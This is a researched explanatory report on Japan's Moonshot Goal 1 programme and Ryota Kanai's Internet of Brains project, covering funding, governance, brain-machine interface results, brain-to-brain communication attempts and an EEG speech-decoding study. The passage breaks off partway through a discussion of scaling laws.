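# Japan's Moonshot projects on brain interfaces, avatars and artificial intelligence

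## What is the Moonshot programme, and what does it mean by a cybernetic avatar?

The Moonshot Research and Development Program (the Moonshot programme) is a Japanese government scheme that funds long-range research under ten national goals. The deadline is 2050 for nine of the goals and 2040 for the one on medical care. The goals range from a fault-tolerant quantum computer (Goal 6) to the control of typhoons and heavy rain (Goal 8). Goal 1 is a society in which people are free from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time", and research on it began in December 2020. Its projects develop robots, on-screen characters and in-body devices that a person operates remotely. They also develop brain-machine interfaces (BMIs), which turn measured brain activity into commands, text or speech, or send signals back to the brain.

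Ryota Kanai, a consciousness researcher who founded the company Araya, manages the Internet of Brains, one of the seven Goal 1 projects. His background connects this robotics and neurotechnology programme to the recent history of Japanese consciousness research. It also raises the question of whether the programme's funding steered that field toward joining humans with AI and away from work on the dangers of advanced AI. The answer depends partly on who set the direction, and when.

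### Who decides and who pays

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a body in the Cabinet Office, set up the programme in December 2018 together with the government's Headquarters for Healthcare Policy. Their founding paper, *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018), presents it as a successor to ImPACT, a five-year research programme that began in 2013 and was also meant to take on hard problems without fear of failure. A second motive was foreign competition. The Cabinet Office's *About Moonshot Research and Development Program* describes the European Union, the United States and China as investing in high-risk research on a much larger scale than Japan.

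CSTI chooses the goals, with advice from outside experts. A ministry then writes a research concept for each goal, and a funding agency turns the concept into projects. For Goal 1 the ministry is the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) and the agency is the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). A Strategy Promotion Council, with members from industry, research and the ministries, hears progress reports each year and approves the mix of projects.

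JST appointed Norihiro Hagita, a professor at Osaka University of Arts, as programme director to oversee all of Goal 1. Under the Cabinet Office's operating guidelines for the programme, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の運用・評価指針* (2020), the director drafts a plan of which projects to run and how to divide resources among them, and JST makes the final decision. Each project has a manager, who recruits researchers and has the authority to run the work. A manager like Kanai therefore has a good deal of freedom over method, but CSTI sets the goal.

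Support lasts ten years at most. Projects are reviewed along the way, and in the fifth year CSTI decides whether a goal continues. On 28 November 2025 it decided to continue Goal 1, but with new targets, as the Cabinet Office recorded in *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 ＣＳＴＩ５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について* (2026).

### From an ageing population to "Avatar Capitalism"

The idea behind Goal 1 comes from a working group that reported to an international symposium in Tokyo in December 2019. A council of experts had already drawn up 25 sample goals, including "cyborg technology" and avatars that could handle most of daily life. The working group's report, JST's *Expanding human potential toward a society* (2019), combined these into one concept, the cybernetic avatar.

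The group started from Japan's ageing population and shrinking workforce. It expected rural communities to collapse, social security costs to soar and domestic consumption to fall. Age, disability or caring for a relative ties many people who could contribute to one place. The group reasoned that if they could work through a machine somewhere else, the country would regain some of the labour it was losing. One of its examples is a person who spends half an hour at a factory in Brazil and the next hour in a New York shop before an early meeting in Tokyo.

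The group called the economic side of this "Avatar Capitalism". Avatars would be a new form of capital, which individuals or companies could own or share, and which would carry a person's skills wherever someone needed them. The group had read the economist Thomas Piketty on inequality and hoped that shared avatars would narrow the social divide. The group's case for this was weak. Its main evidence was that the ride-hailing firms Grab and Go-Jek had brought financial services and jobs to people in Southeast Asia without bank accounts, and it left the theory for later study. The report also describes a future in which a "handful of individuals" run all industrial activity through avatars. That would solve a labour shortage, but it is hard to see how it would spread opportunity.

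The working group described the cybernetic avatar as a merger of AI, cyborg technology, materials science and biotechnology. It expected people to control avatars directly from the brain through BMIs, as well as by moving their bodies. As an extreme case, it mentioned "reprogramming of the central nervous system" to supplement memory and experience. The plan therefore included joining people to machines, including AI, a year before Kanai's project started.

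CSTI adopted the goal on 23 January 2020, and MEXT published its research concept in February. The working group's "C-Avatar Capitalism for Diversity and Inclusion" became "cybernetic avatar infrastructure for diversity and inclusion". The working group had proposed targets only for 2050, and CSTI added intermediate ones for 2030.

MEXT's *Moonshot Goal 1 R&D Concept* (2020) surveys Japan's research strengths. In 2016–2018 Japanese researchers produced 22.5% of the world's conference papers on tele-existence (the sense of being present somewhere else through a machine), 18.3% of those on haptics (touch technology) and 6.8% of those on brain-machine interfaces. MEXT gave Japan's basic research in computational brain science the top grade and its applied research one grade lower. Judging by these shares, Japan was building on an existing strength in remote-controlled robots but trying more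 to catch up in brain interfaces. The survey also lists AI safety among several subjects that need attention because people and machines are so closely related, though neither of the goal's two targets mentions it.

### The original targets

Each target has a step for 2030 and an end point for 2050. In the English version on the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* page, they come to this:

- **Avatar infrastructure, 2030:** technology and infrastructure with which one person can operate more than ten avatars on a single task, "at the same speed and accuracy as one avatar".
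- **Avatar infrastructure, 2050:** technology and infrastructure for large-scale, complex tasks that combine large numbers of robots and avatars, with multiple people operating them remotely.
- **Avatar life, 2030:** technology with which anyone who wishes can augment their physical, cognitive and perceptual capabilities for specific tasks, and the proposal of a new lifestyle "that will be welcomed by society".
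- **Avatar life, 2050:** technology with which anyone who wishes can augment the same capabilities "to the top level", and the spread of such a lifestyle.

The Japanese text differs slightly. *目標1「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」* (Hagita, 2025) reproduces a version in which the first target is ten or more avatars, so exactly ten would be enough. The lifestyle only has to take account of social norms, which is a weaker requirement than society welcoming it.

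Only the first of the four includes a number. It can be tested by counting avatars, timing a task and comparing the error rate with that of a person running a single avatar. "Specific tasks" could mean almost anything, and a project can propose a lifestyle by publishing a document. This is hard to reconcile with one of the Cabinet Office's own criteria for Moonshot goals, that it must be possible to verify whether they have been achieved.

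In its call, MEXT asked applicants to fill some of this gap themselves. They had to describe what they would achieve three, five and ten years after selection, working both forward from current technology and backward from an imagined 2050. They also had to plan for international standards and for ethical, legal and social issues.

### What counts as an avatar

MEXT's definition of a cybernetic avatar covers proxies, such as a robot or 3D image that a person operates from a distance. It also covers the use of robotics and information technology to augment a person's own physical or cognitive abilities. This is wider than the everyday meaning of an avatar, a figure that stands in for someone on a screen. It includes a powered exoskeleton, for example, which doesn't stand in for anyone.

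Hagita (2021), in *Overview of the program on Moonshot Goal 1*, illustrated the programme's ambition with imagined scenes from 2050. In one, more than a thousand avatars carry out a rescue at a disaster site. In another, an artist installs an expert's craftsmanship in their own brain. In a third, tiny avatars inside the body prevent and treat disease.

JST now sorts the avatars into three kinds, which it lists on its *Moonshot Goal 1* page:

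- **Social avatars** (JST's term is "Socio CA") extend what individuals and groups can do in the outside world. A robot that a person at home uses to serve customers in a café is an example.
- **BMI-controlled avatars** ("BMI-CA") take their instructions from brain activity. JST describes their purpose as better communication for people with disabilities.
- **In-body avatars** ("In-body CA") work inside the body, to monitor its condition and to allow treatment with few side effects.

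The BMI group is a recent addition. In April 2025 Hagita still used only two categories, social and in-body, and classed Kanai's avatars as social.

In-body avatars are the furthest from the usual meaning of "avatar". One team is developing a capsule that measures temperature and acidity inside the body and charges itself from stomach acid. Another is working with immune cells, using a modified T cell to find a cancerous or aged cell and a modified natural killer cell to destroy it. In-body avatars resemble a robot waiter in that a person, here a doctor outside the body, is supposed to control them remotely. But a treatment based on modified immune cells has little else in common with a remote-controlled robot, so progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other.

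JST chose three projects in 2020 and added four in 2022. Two of the new projects work on in-body avatars. The other two provide the legal and security arrangements and reliable communications that all the projects need.

| Chosen | Project manager | Institution | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hiroshi Ishiguro | The University of Osaka | Let a user operate several avatars remotely, with considerate service and conversation, for work, education, healthcare and daily life |
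| 2020 | Ryota Kanai | Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) | Build avatars that follow a person's intention, which AI estimates from brain activity, signals at the body's surface and interactions |
| 2020 | Kouta Minamizawa | Keio University | Let people with diverse physical conditions share skills and experiences through avatars |
| 2022 | Fumihito Arai | The University of Tokyo | Monitor health and diagnose disease with groups of devices inside the body, from millimetre to nanometre scale |
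| 2022 | Yoko Yamanishi | Kyushu University | Use remotely controlled avatars within cells to inspect disease-causing cells and remove them |
| 2022 | Fumio Shimpo | Keio University | Authenticate avatars and their operators, and work out the law and ethics of their use |
| 2022 | Takeshi Matsumura | National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | Keep avatars under control when signals lag, fluctuate or fail |

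Kanai's project uses the name "Internet of Brains" but appears in official documents as "Liberation from Biological Limitations via Physical, Cognitive and Perceptual Augmentation".

### How much money

Appropriations for all ten Moonshot goals from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2024 add up to about 427 billion yen, based on the table in the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議の進め方等について*. The total covers four funding agencies and includes a 2023 supplementary budget and a 2024 budget that were still drafts at the time. About 96% came from four supplementary budgets, so the money arrives in occasional large payments, which the agencies hold in funds and spend over several years.

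JST's part of the programme covers seven goals. By 2 May 2025 the agency had received 315.5 billion yen. JST's *革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱第５条に基づく公表事項* (2025) gives that sum as the size of the fund, but it equals the total of all payments since March 2019, and JST had already spent a good part of it. The balance at the end of March 2025 was 201.5 billion yen, according to MEXT's annual report on the fund, *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構令和６年度特定公募型研究開発業務（ムーンショット型研究開発）に関する報告書及び同報告書に付する文部科学大臣の意見* (2025). Nearly half of the total came in one payment of 152.2 billion yen in March 2024, partly to start a new goal on fusion energy.

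In fiscal 2024, which ended in March 2025, JST spent 38.2 billion yen on the seven goals, of which 36.6 billion went to research and 1.7 billion to administration. It expected to spend 44.2 billion the following year.

MEXT's report does not divide the spending by goal. An equal seventh of the 2024 research money would be about 5.2 billion yen, but there is no reason to think the shares are equal, since Goal 6 had twelve projects that year, Goal 1 seven and the new fusion goal three. The 2022 call, which drew eleven applicants and filled four places, is a better guide to the scale of one project. The Cabinet Office's *目標１、３、４、６における研究開発等の進め方について* (2022) gives a ceiling of roughly 2 to 3 billion yen per project, including overheads, for the four fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Kanai's project started two years earlier under a different call, so the ceiling shows only what JST thought reasonable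 for the later projects. The programme's headline totals of hundreds of billions of yen certainly don't show how much the Internet of Brains received.

### Brain interfaces, consciousness and catastrophic risk

BMIs differ most in where the sensor sits. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the skull weakens and blurs the signal. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that a surgeon places on the surface of the brain, where the signal is much clearer. An endovascular interface lies between the two. A doctor threads an electrode through a blood vessel to the brain, without opening the skull. JST noted in its 2025 review of the seven projects, *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）*, that Kanai's project works on all three levels, and also on sensing without any contact with the body.

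Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. When a person speaks, EEG electrodes on the scalp also pick up this activity from the jaw, tongue and face, so a system that seems to decode speech from the brain may be decoding muscle signals instead.

Consciousness science studies what makes a state of a brain, or possibly of a machine, an experience. For instance, the brain stays active in dreamless sleep, yet the sleeper experiences nothing, and researchers want to know what is missing. A BMI can work without an answer, because software that turns brain signals into text needs only a reliable statistical link between the two. A consciousness researcher who takes up BMIs may therefore be testing ideas about experience with better tools, or may simply have moved into engineering.

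Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. It includes AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Goal 1 funds a different kind of safety work. Shimpo's team wants to stop impostors from taking over someone's avatar, and Matsumura's wants to keep a robot from going astray when its connection drops. Both teams are guarding against a criminal or a bad network, and they assume that the AI itself will follow instructions.

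## What was the Internet of Brains meant to be, and has it linked any brains?

Kanai planned to read people's intentions with several kinds of BMI, use AI to turn those intentions into the actions of many avatars at once, and pass information directly from one brain to another. The project has made most of its progress on reading intentions. Programme director Hagita's list of its achievements in March 2026, after five years of work, did not include a link between two brains.

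### The original idea

The slides that introduced the project, Kanai's *Liberation from Biological Limitations via Physical, Cognitive and Perceptual Augmentation*, start with things people would like to be rid of, such as fatigue, past trauma, and the loss of muscle control in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Kanai also wanted to help people learn skills faster, do many tasks at once and communicate more quickly. One slide shows a person who sees an apple and thinks "Apple!". A computer picks up the brain signals and uses them to speak the word, control an avatar, or perform "Direct Transfer to Another Brain".

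Kanai proposed "contactless" BMIs in addition to invasive ones, which need surgery and perform best, and non-invasive ones such as EEG, which are safer. Contactless BMIs use cameras and other sensors to infer what people want or how they feel from their posture, gaze and movements. They do not measure the brain, so they are not brain interfaces in the usual sense.

An early poster, ATR's *ムーンショット目標１でのBMIに関する取り組み*, describes a plan to use mathematical methods to extract intentions and concepts from brain data, and AI to operate many avatars simultaneously. Combining the two would lead to a technology for sharing information directly between brains. People would then communicate directly with one another and with AI, which is what "Internet of Brains" means. The project called this "Think Communication". In the near term, it planned a demonstration in animals.

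The programme's milestones were also more modest. *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」* (Hagita, 2026) lists those for BMI-controlled avatars. By 2023, people were to be able to convey to others some of the words and actions they imagine. The 2025 milestone is the same without the word "some".

Kanai's annual report for fiscal 2021, *実施状況報告書 2021年度版*, sets out in full a longer and harder version of the project's goal for 2025. Anyone would be able to combine AI-assisted avatars that accurately decode imagined words and actions. With them, people would do more work than one person can and communicate faster than speech. Disabled people who chose to have surgery would, in some functions, do more than one person can.

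None of these milestones requires a link to a second brain. A system can convey an imagined word to another person by decoding it and playing it through a loudspeaker. The programme's outside evaluators were therefore able to judge the 2025 milestones met without any brain-to-brain link. The project's own 2030 milestone, as described in a JST profile, mentions sharing experiences with other consenting people, but through avatars.

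### ATR, Araya and the partner laboratories

Kanai's formal post is at ATR, which leads the project and runs its management office. The office handles finance, patents, reports and publicity. Araya, where Kanai is chief executive, is one of the research partners and had three of the project's research tasks in fiscal 2022. Kanai led one, which looked for new technologies and built tools that all the teams could use. Shuntaro Sasai led another, on the mathematics of sharing brain information, and Kai Arulkumaran led the third, on AI that controls robots.

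Kanai managed the project from ATR while his own company, Araya, carried out part of it. The project manager reviews each team's progress and has to approve its papers before publication, so Kanai was supervising Araya's work as well as the other teams'.

By the end of fiscal 2022 the project had 19 principal investigators and five themes. Kanai, in *実施状況報告書 2022年度版*, lists them as follows.

| Theme | Work | Principal investigators |
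|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Estimate intentions and mental states in daily life, with scalp electrodes and contactless sensors | Junichi Ushiba (Keio University), Shinichi Furuya and Ai Koizumi (Sony Computer Science Laboratories), Katsumi Watanabe (Waseda University), Kimitaka Nakazawa (University of Tokyo) |
| Middleware | Turn brain and body data into commands, speech, images and concepts that different brains share | Shuntaro Sasai and Kai Arulkumaran (Araya), Ryusuke Hayashi (National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, AIST), Masafumi Oizumi and Jun Rekimoto (University of Tokyo), Hideki Koike (Tokyo Institute of Technology) |
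| Core technology | Record from and stimulate the brain with implants, in animals and patients | Misako Komatsu (Tokyo Institute of Technology), Yukio Nishimura (Tokyo Metropolitan Institute of Medical Science), Takufumi Yanagisawa (Osaka University) |
| Common platform | Find new technologies, write public guides to neurotechnology, study the law | Ryota Kanai (Araya), Mitsuaki Takemi and Keigo Komamura (Keio University) |
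| Minimally invasive technology | Record from inside the brain's blood vessels | Tsuyoshi Sekitani and Hajime Nakamura (Osaka University) |

The fifth theme began only in the second half of that year. In January 2022 Kanai had also grouped many of the laboratories into two teams. Ushiba's team was to develop "Brain Assistant", an application that reads brain data in everyday life. Sasai's team took on Think Communication, and its stated goal in the 2021 report was direct communication between brains.

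Two foreign researchers joined later: David Grayden of the University of Melbourne and Edward Chang of the University of California, San Francisco. Both work on implanted interfaces.

### Brain to machine

Yanagisawa's group gave the clearest demonstration of reading from the brain, with epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside the skull. The researchers took one still image per second from a 60-minute video and wrote a description of each. A program called word2vec converted each word of a description into a list of 1,000 numbers that represent its meaning, and the average of these lists was the image's "meaning vector". The group then showed in 17 patients that software could use activity at the brain's surface to estimate the meaning vector of what a patient was watching.

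Four people went on to control a screen by imagining things. The researchers told them what kind of image to imagine, the software estimated a vector from their brain signals, and the screen displayed the still with the closest vector. The estimated vectors were significantly closer to the requested meaning than to other meanings. The system chose from a fixed set of stills and did not reconstruct the imagined picture.

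The project reached many more people with scalp electrodes. Ushiba's group recorded EEG, muscle activity and eye movements from more than 100 volunteers and developed an EEG headset shaped like headphones. At the BMI Brainpic event, school students and people with cerebral palsy or neuromuscular disease used these headsets to race avatars in the video game Fortnite, according to JST's *Development of IoB Interfaces* (2023). Ushiba's group later made the control more accurate by adding sensors that detect which way a user leans or looks, and AI that steers the avatar around obstacles. These additions make the avatar easier to use, but they also make it harder to tell how much of the control comes from the brain. Nakazawa's group found that the headphones recorded fairly good EEG when the wearer kept still but picked up too much noise when the wearer walked.

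Sasai's group built an email system in which the user says the name of a colour and software decodes the colour from brain activity to operate the Gmail page. ChatGPT writes several possible replies, and the user selects one, so the decoded brain activity is used to choose from a short menu rather than to compose sentences. Because the user speaks, the decoder could also be using muscle signals.

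With Arulkumaran, Sasai also sent decoded words over the internet to an AI agent, which moved a robot arm at another location. Early in that work, in fiscal 2022, Arulkumaran's team had no neuroscientist and, as Kanai reported, failed to develop a working EEG decoder of its own.

The project was still some way from using the many avatars originally planned. Ushiba's public demonstrations that year used one avatar. For tests of controlling several, Kanai's team had so far chosen a set of simple computer games and shown that AI assistance raised a human player's score in one of them, Lunar Lander.

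Komatsu's group recorded from electrodes on the brains of freely moving marmosets, and Sasai's group used the data to predict what an animal was about to do. Marmosets can't say what they intend, so the researchers gave them a touch panel, a table and a dish of water to make their intentions easier to label. The predictions were more than 85% accurate in real time, and the group used them to make a virtual marmoset behave like the real one.

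### Machine to brain

The project has made less progress in sending signals into the brain. In the results Kanai reported for fiscal 2021 and 2022, only animals received such signals. Most were monkeys, but the blood-vessel team also used its electrodes to stimulate the brains of pigs and recorded a response.

Nishimura's group put an electrode into a monkey's nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in motivation, and had the monkey's own grip trigger a small current there. The monkey succeeded at the gripping task far more often in sessions with stimulation. After several of these sessions the group switched the current off, and the improvement lasted for two weeks. A second monkey showed the same tendency. In tests the year before, stimulated monkeys had reacted faster and used more force, but they had also made more false starts. Kanai's introductory slides present this work as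 a possible help for people with depression.

This effect on the brain could be useful, but the monkey receives no information from the current, except perhaps that gripping is worth the effort. Yanagisawa's group was closer to sending information. It planned to find out how much information a person can take in through electrodes on the part of the brain that handles touch, and by 2022 it had ethical approval to try. Up to then it had stimulated only monkeys, and had found that a weaker current was enough if it stimulated several points at once.

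Nishimura's group also implanted long-term stimulating electrodes deep in the brains of two monkeys, but one electrode stopped working after about a month and the other never worked. A shortage of rhesus macaques during the pandemic set back Yanagisawa's tests of a fully implanted device.

A machine can also teach a person something without electrodes. Furuya, who leads the project's research on musicians, and colleagues showed this in *Surmounting the ceiling effect of motor expertise by novel sensory experience with a hand exoskeleton* (Science Robotics, 2025). The 118 participants were expert pianists, who first practised a fast finger exercise at home for two weeks, until they stopped getting faster. Then, in the laboratory, a robotic exoskeleton that can move each finger separately moved the fingers of their right hand for 30 minutes.

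One group of pianists felt complex movements at a speed they could not reach on their own, while others felt fast but simple movements, or complex but slow ones. Only the first group could play faster than their previous limit afterwards, and their left hand, which had not been in the exoskeleton, also improved. To look for a change in the brain, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, which makes the fingers twitch. The pattern of twitches changed after the training.

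The improvement in the left hand is good evidence that the pianists learned something and that the robot had not merely loosened their fingers. But the exoskeleton is not a brain link. It took no instructions from a brain, and it affected the pianist's brain through the nerves that normally sense movement in the hand. The skill did not come from another pianist either, since the researchers programmed the movements. The study tested only experts who had reached a plateau, so it does not show that a beginner could acquire a skill this way.

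### Brain to brain

Other researchers had linked human brains, in a limited sense, before the project began. They recorded the sender's brain activity with EEG and stimulated the receiver's brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse. A pulse over the visual part of the brain can make a person see a flash of light that is not there.

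Carles Grau and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, used a brain-to-brain link to send the words "hola" and "ciao" from one person in India to three people in France. The sender imagined moving the hands or the feet to signal a one or a zero. The receivers saw a flash for one digit and nothing for the other. The link carried about two bits a minute.

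In *BrainNet*, Linxing Jiang, Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2019) connected the brains of three people at a time, testing five groups on a game like Tetris. Two senders could see the whole screen and decided whether to turn a falling block. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, and the EEG picked up the rate. The receiver could not see where the block had to fit. For each sender's answer, a magnetic pulse made the receiver see a flash for "turn" and no flash for "don't turn". The receiver then made the choice using EEG. The senders could correct a mistake in a second round. The groups made the right move 81.25% of the time on average. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one sender's messages, the receivers learned to trust the other sender.

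In both experiments the sender and receiver agreed on a code beforehand, and the sender transmitted a yes or a no. This is like signalling with a torch, except that the flash is inside the receiver's head. Kanai's example of the apple would require much more, because the receiver's brain would have to take in a concept.

The project first treated this as a problem of translation. When two people look at the same picture, their brain activity has different spatial patterns. If both have seen many of the same pictures, software can learn to convert one person's patterns into something like the other's, a method called hyperalignment. By 2022 the project had applied for a patent on a way to translate between brains. Hayashi's group at AIST passed visual information from one artificial neural network to another, then ran initial tests of transfer between brains using data from Yanagisawa's patients.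 These tests compared recordings and did not send anything into anyone's brain.

Sasai's group also simulated two connected brains on a computer. The simulated brains synchronised most when the connection ran between their dorsolateral prefrontal areas, at the front of the head. The study involved no living brains, but the result might suggest where to place a real link.

Nishimura's group came closest to connecting two people, though its experiment did not involve the brain. Muscle activity in a healthy volunteer's arm switched on an electrical stimulator in another room of the same institute, over the internal network. The group meant this as preparation for sending nerve signals from one person to another, and had ethical approval for such a trial.

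Komatsu's group prepared the animal demonstration. In fiscal 2021 it recorded from the brains of two marmosets in separate cages while they called to each other, which Kanai described as a world first for non-human primates. The group next planned to decode the calls from brain activity and let the two animals communicate in a virtual environment. A year later it was still adjusting the loudspeakers and expected to connect the decoder in fiscal 2023. Even if the demonstration had fully succeeded, the listening animal would still have heard the call through its ears.

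Neither of these annual reports describes a direct link between two living brains, human or animal. Nor does Hagita's 2026 presentation, which covers the first five years and claims many world firsts. For Kanai's project, Hagita lists better decoding of brain signals from the scalp, electrodes in the blood vessels of pigs, and work on international ethics. A successful brain-to-brain link would have been the project's most newsworthy result, so the programme director is very unlikely to have left it out.

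Descriptions of the project had by then also largely dropped the aim of linking brains. In 2023 JST named the project's two applications as Brain Assistant and "X Communication". X Communication decodes concepts and images that come to mind so that the user can control robots, vehicles and avatars, and its definition does not mention another brain. The opening summaries of Kanai's next two annual reports, *実施状況報告書 2023年度版* and *実施状況報告書 2024年度版*, describe operating avatars and faster communication for disabled people. In October 2024 Kanai's *Building Trust in Neurotechnology* described the project as "primarily focusing on" invasive and non-invasive BMIs. The JST profile's list of partners for April 2026 does not include the institute where Nishimura's group did the muscle experiment.

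The most likely reason is technical. A brain-to-brain link has to read from one brain and write to another, and the project had made far more progress on reading. Writing a concept into a human brain would require knowing which pattern of stimulation produces it, and the animal experiments are far from showing this.

### The "At-will Translator"

A second Moonshot project, led by Kenichiro Tsutsui of Tohoku University, has a name that suggests something similar. It is developing a "Jizai Hon-yaku-ki", or "At-will Translator", to connect "various minds". The project runs from September 2022 to March 2027, according to developmental-robotics.jp's *Development of "Jizai Hon-yaku-ki (At-will Translator)" connecting various minds*. Its funding comes from Goal 9, which aims to increase peace of mind and vitality by 2050, rather than Goal 1.

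The translator would help people understand one another's state of mind. Tsutsui's *実施状況報告書 2023年度版* says it has two parts. One estimates a person's mental state from EEG, from the activity of the nerves that control functions such as heartbeat, and from exosomes, tiny particles that cells release into body fluids. The other uses virtual reality and robotics to change what the person perceives or how they move. The translator is meant for individuals, pairs and groups of up to a few dozen people. The team decided that its first users would be people with developmental disorders, according to a fiscal 2022 progress report published by JST.

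The translator measures one person and then changes what someone sees, hears or does, so nothing here goes directly from brain to brain. The two projects do overlap in ethics, and they jointly held a symposium on it in August 2023, the Japan Neuroscience Society's *Is "Ethics" Enough for Sustainable Development of Neurotechnology?* (2023).

### How much information gets through

A percentage of correct answers means little without the number of options. Being right half the time is useless with two options and impressive with five hundred. Researchers therefore often convert accuracy into bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For N options and an accuracy of P, the information in each choice is

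B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the value of B for a perfect decoder. The other two are negative and lower B to account for errors. If the decoder only guesses, they cancel the first term and B is zero. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely, that the decoder is equally accurate on each, and that its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options.

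BrainNet had two options and an accuracy of 0.8125, so the formula gives 1 − 0.24 − 0.45, or about 0.30 bits per game. Each group played 16 games, so a session conveyed just under 5 bits, roughly enough to specify one letter of the alphabet.

Scalp decoding at Araya has done better. Motoshige Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law in Neural Data*, recorded 175 hours of EEG from one person who was speaking aloud, and their software identified the right phrase 48% of the time. Taking the number of candidate phrases as 512, the calculation is:

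- log₂ 512 = 9
- 0.48 × log₂ 0.48 = −0.51
- 0.52 × log₂(0.52/511) = −5.17
- B = 9 − 0.51 − 5.17 = 3.3 bits per phrase

If a phrase lasts five seconds, that is about 0.7 bits per second. A perfect decoder would reach only 1.8 bits per second, because a choice from a list of 512 conveys at most 9 bits. The estimate also counts everything the electrodes picked up, including any muscle activity left in the signal.

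Typing is easier to compare with speech, since both produce text. Suppose a person types 20 to 50 characters a minute through a brain interface without mistakes, and someone talking produces 150 English words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, that speech amounts to 900 characters a minute. The number of bits in a character depends on how predictable the text is. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. In real English, a reader can often guess the next letter, so the figure is closer to 1 bit.

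| | Characters per minute | Bits per second at 4.75 bits a character | Bits per second at 1 bit a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow BMI typing | 20 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Faster BMI typing | 50 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Natural speech | 900 | 71 | 15 |

*Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Christophe Coupé and colleagues, 2019) measured speech in 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits per second, which is between the two estimates here. On either assumption, speech is 18 to 45 times as fast as the typing. A Japanese character carries more information than an English letter, so typing at the same speed in Japanese would narrow the gap somewhat.

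The project's 2025 milestone was to exceed the speed of spoken communication. Hagita reports that people entered words faster with electrodes on the surface of the brain than by typing on a smartphone. That would be a real help to someone who cannot speak, but most people talk much faster than they type on a phone.

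## How well can speech be read from outside the skull?

Shuntaro Sasai's group at Araya has done most of the project's work on decoding speech from the scalp, including the 175-hour study of one man. The software identified his phrases about half the time but could not write out what he was saying. It is still unclear how much of the useful signal came from his brain and how much from his facial muscles.

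Even so, this was a large step for EEG. Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues (2024) recount in *Scaling Law in Neural Data* that earlier EEG speech interfaces had at most a few hours of data per person and chose among 13 words or fewer. Some methods for turning EEG from silent reading into free text had seemed to do much better, but their developers later acknowledged a flaw in the evaluation, which gave the software the correct previous words as it predicted the next one. Without those words, the software did not do significantly better than chance.

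### How the decoder works

The man read aloud at his own pace from novels, text-based games and collections of sentences over 48 days. The researchers shaved his hair and attached 128 electrodes to the left side of his head, over the brain's language areas. At the same time, they recorded his voice and electrical signals from around his left eye and his lips.

The researchers cut the recordings into five-second windows of EEG and matching sound, and discarded windows that were less than one-fifth speech. The cuts ignore where sentences begin and end, so a "phrase" in this study is whatever the man said in five seconds.

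Two neural networks then turn each window into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. One, wav2vec 2.0, processes the sound. It was already trained on other speech recordings, and the researchers left it unchanged. The other processes the EEG and starts from random settings.

Training adjusts the EEG network until its vector for a window resembles the sound vector for the same window and differs from the sound vectors for other windows. Researchers call this contrastive training. The network works through the data in batches of N windows, here 512, and tries to reduce this loss:

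L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(eᵢ · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eᵢ · aⱼ) ]

Here eᵢ and aᵢ are the EEG and sound vectors for window i. All vectors have length one, so the dot product of two vectors measures how nearly they point in the same direction. The top of the fraction is the match between the EEG and its own sound, and the bottom adds up the EEG's matches with all 512 sounds in the batch. At the start of training, all the sounds match the EEG roughly equally, so each fraction is about 1/512 and the loss is about 6.2. The loss falls as the EEG matches its own sound more closely than the other 511.

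The method comes from CLIP, a system that matches pictures with captions. The method needs no transcripts, because the timing of the recording shows which sound belongs with which section of the EEG.

Researchers at Meta had used it before on people who were listening to speech. *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 169 volunteers, recorded with either EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. From three seconds of MEG, the software identified the right stretch of speech out of 1,594 up to 44% of the time. It did much worse with EEG, where the right answer was among its ten best guesses out of 2,604 at most 19% of the time.

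The researchers tested Araya's decoder on EEG windows from the last tenth of the recordings, which they had not used in training. For each window, the software ranked 512 sound vectors from the same part of the recordings by their similarity to the EEG vector. Top-1 accuracy is the share of windows for which the right sound ranked first, and top-10 accuracy is the share for which it ranked in the first ten.

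Sato and colleagues call this a "zero-shot" test, meaning that the decoder had no training examples of the phrases it had to identify. However, 85% of the distinct words in the test had also appeared in the training data. The decoder also chose from a list that always included the right answer, and nobody can prepare such a list for a real conversation.

The group also tried to do without a list by training another network to turn the EEG vectors back into sound. On a standard measure of the difference between two voices, the result scored 4.68 decibels, within the range of 3.8 to 5.0 for systems that use surgical implants. Sato and colleagues warn that differences in sampling rate and silences make the scores hard to compare. The output resembled the man's voice, but the words were hard to make out. The measure isn't much use for judging a speech aid if such output can score about the same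 as intelligible speech.

### What more data did

With all the training data, top-1 accuracy was 48.5% and top-10 accuracy was 76.0%. Guessing would give about 0.2% and 2%. With about 10 hours of data, a typical amount for EEG research, top-1 accuracy was only 2.5%.

The 175 hours cover the whole recording, including pauses and the parts kept for testing. The decoder apparently learned from about 92 hours, since one thirty-second of its training data came to 2.89 hours in one comparison.

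A scaling law is a regular relationship between the amount of data, or the size of a model, and how well the model performs. The term became common in research on language models, where the error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data. Such a law usually has the form

error = a × D^(−b)

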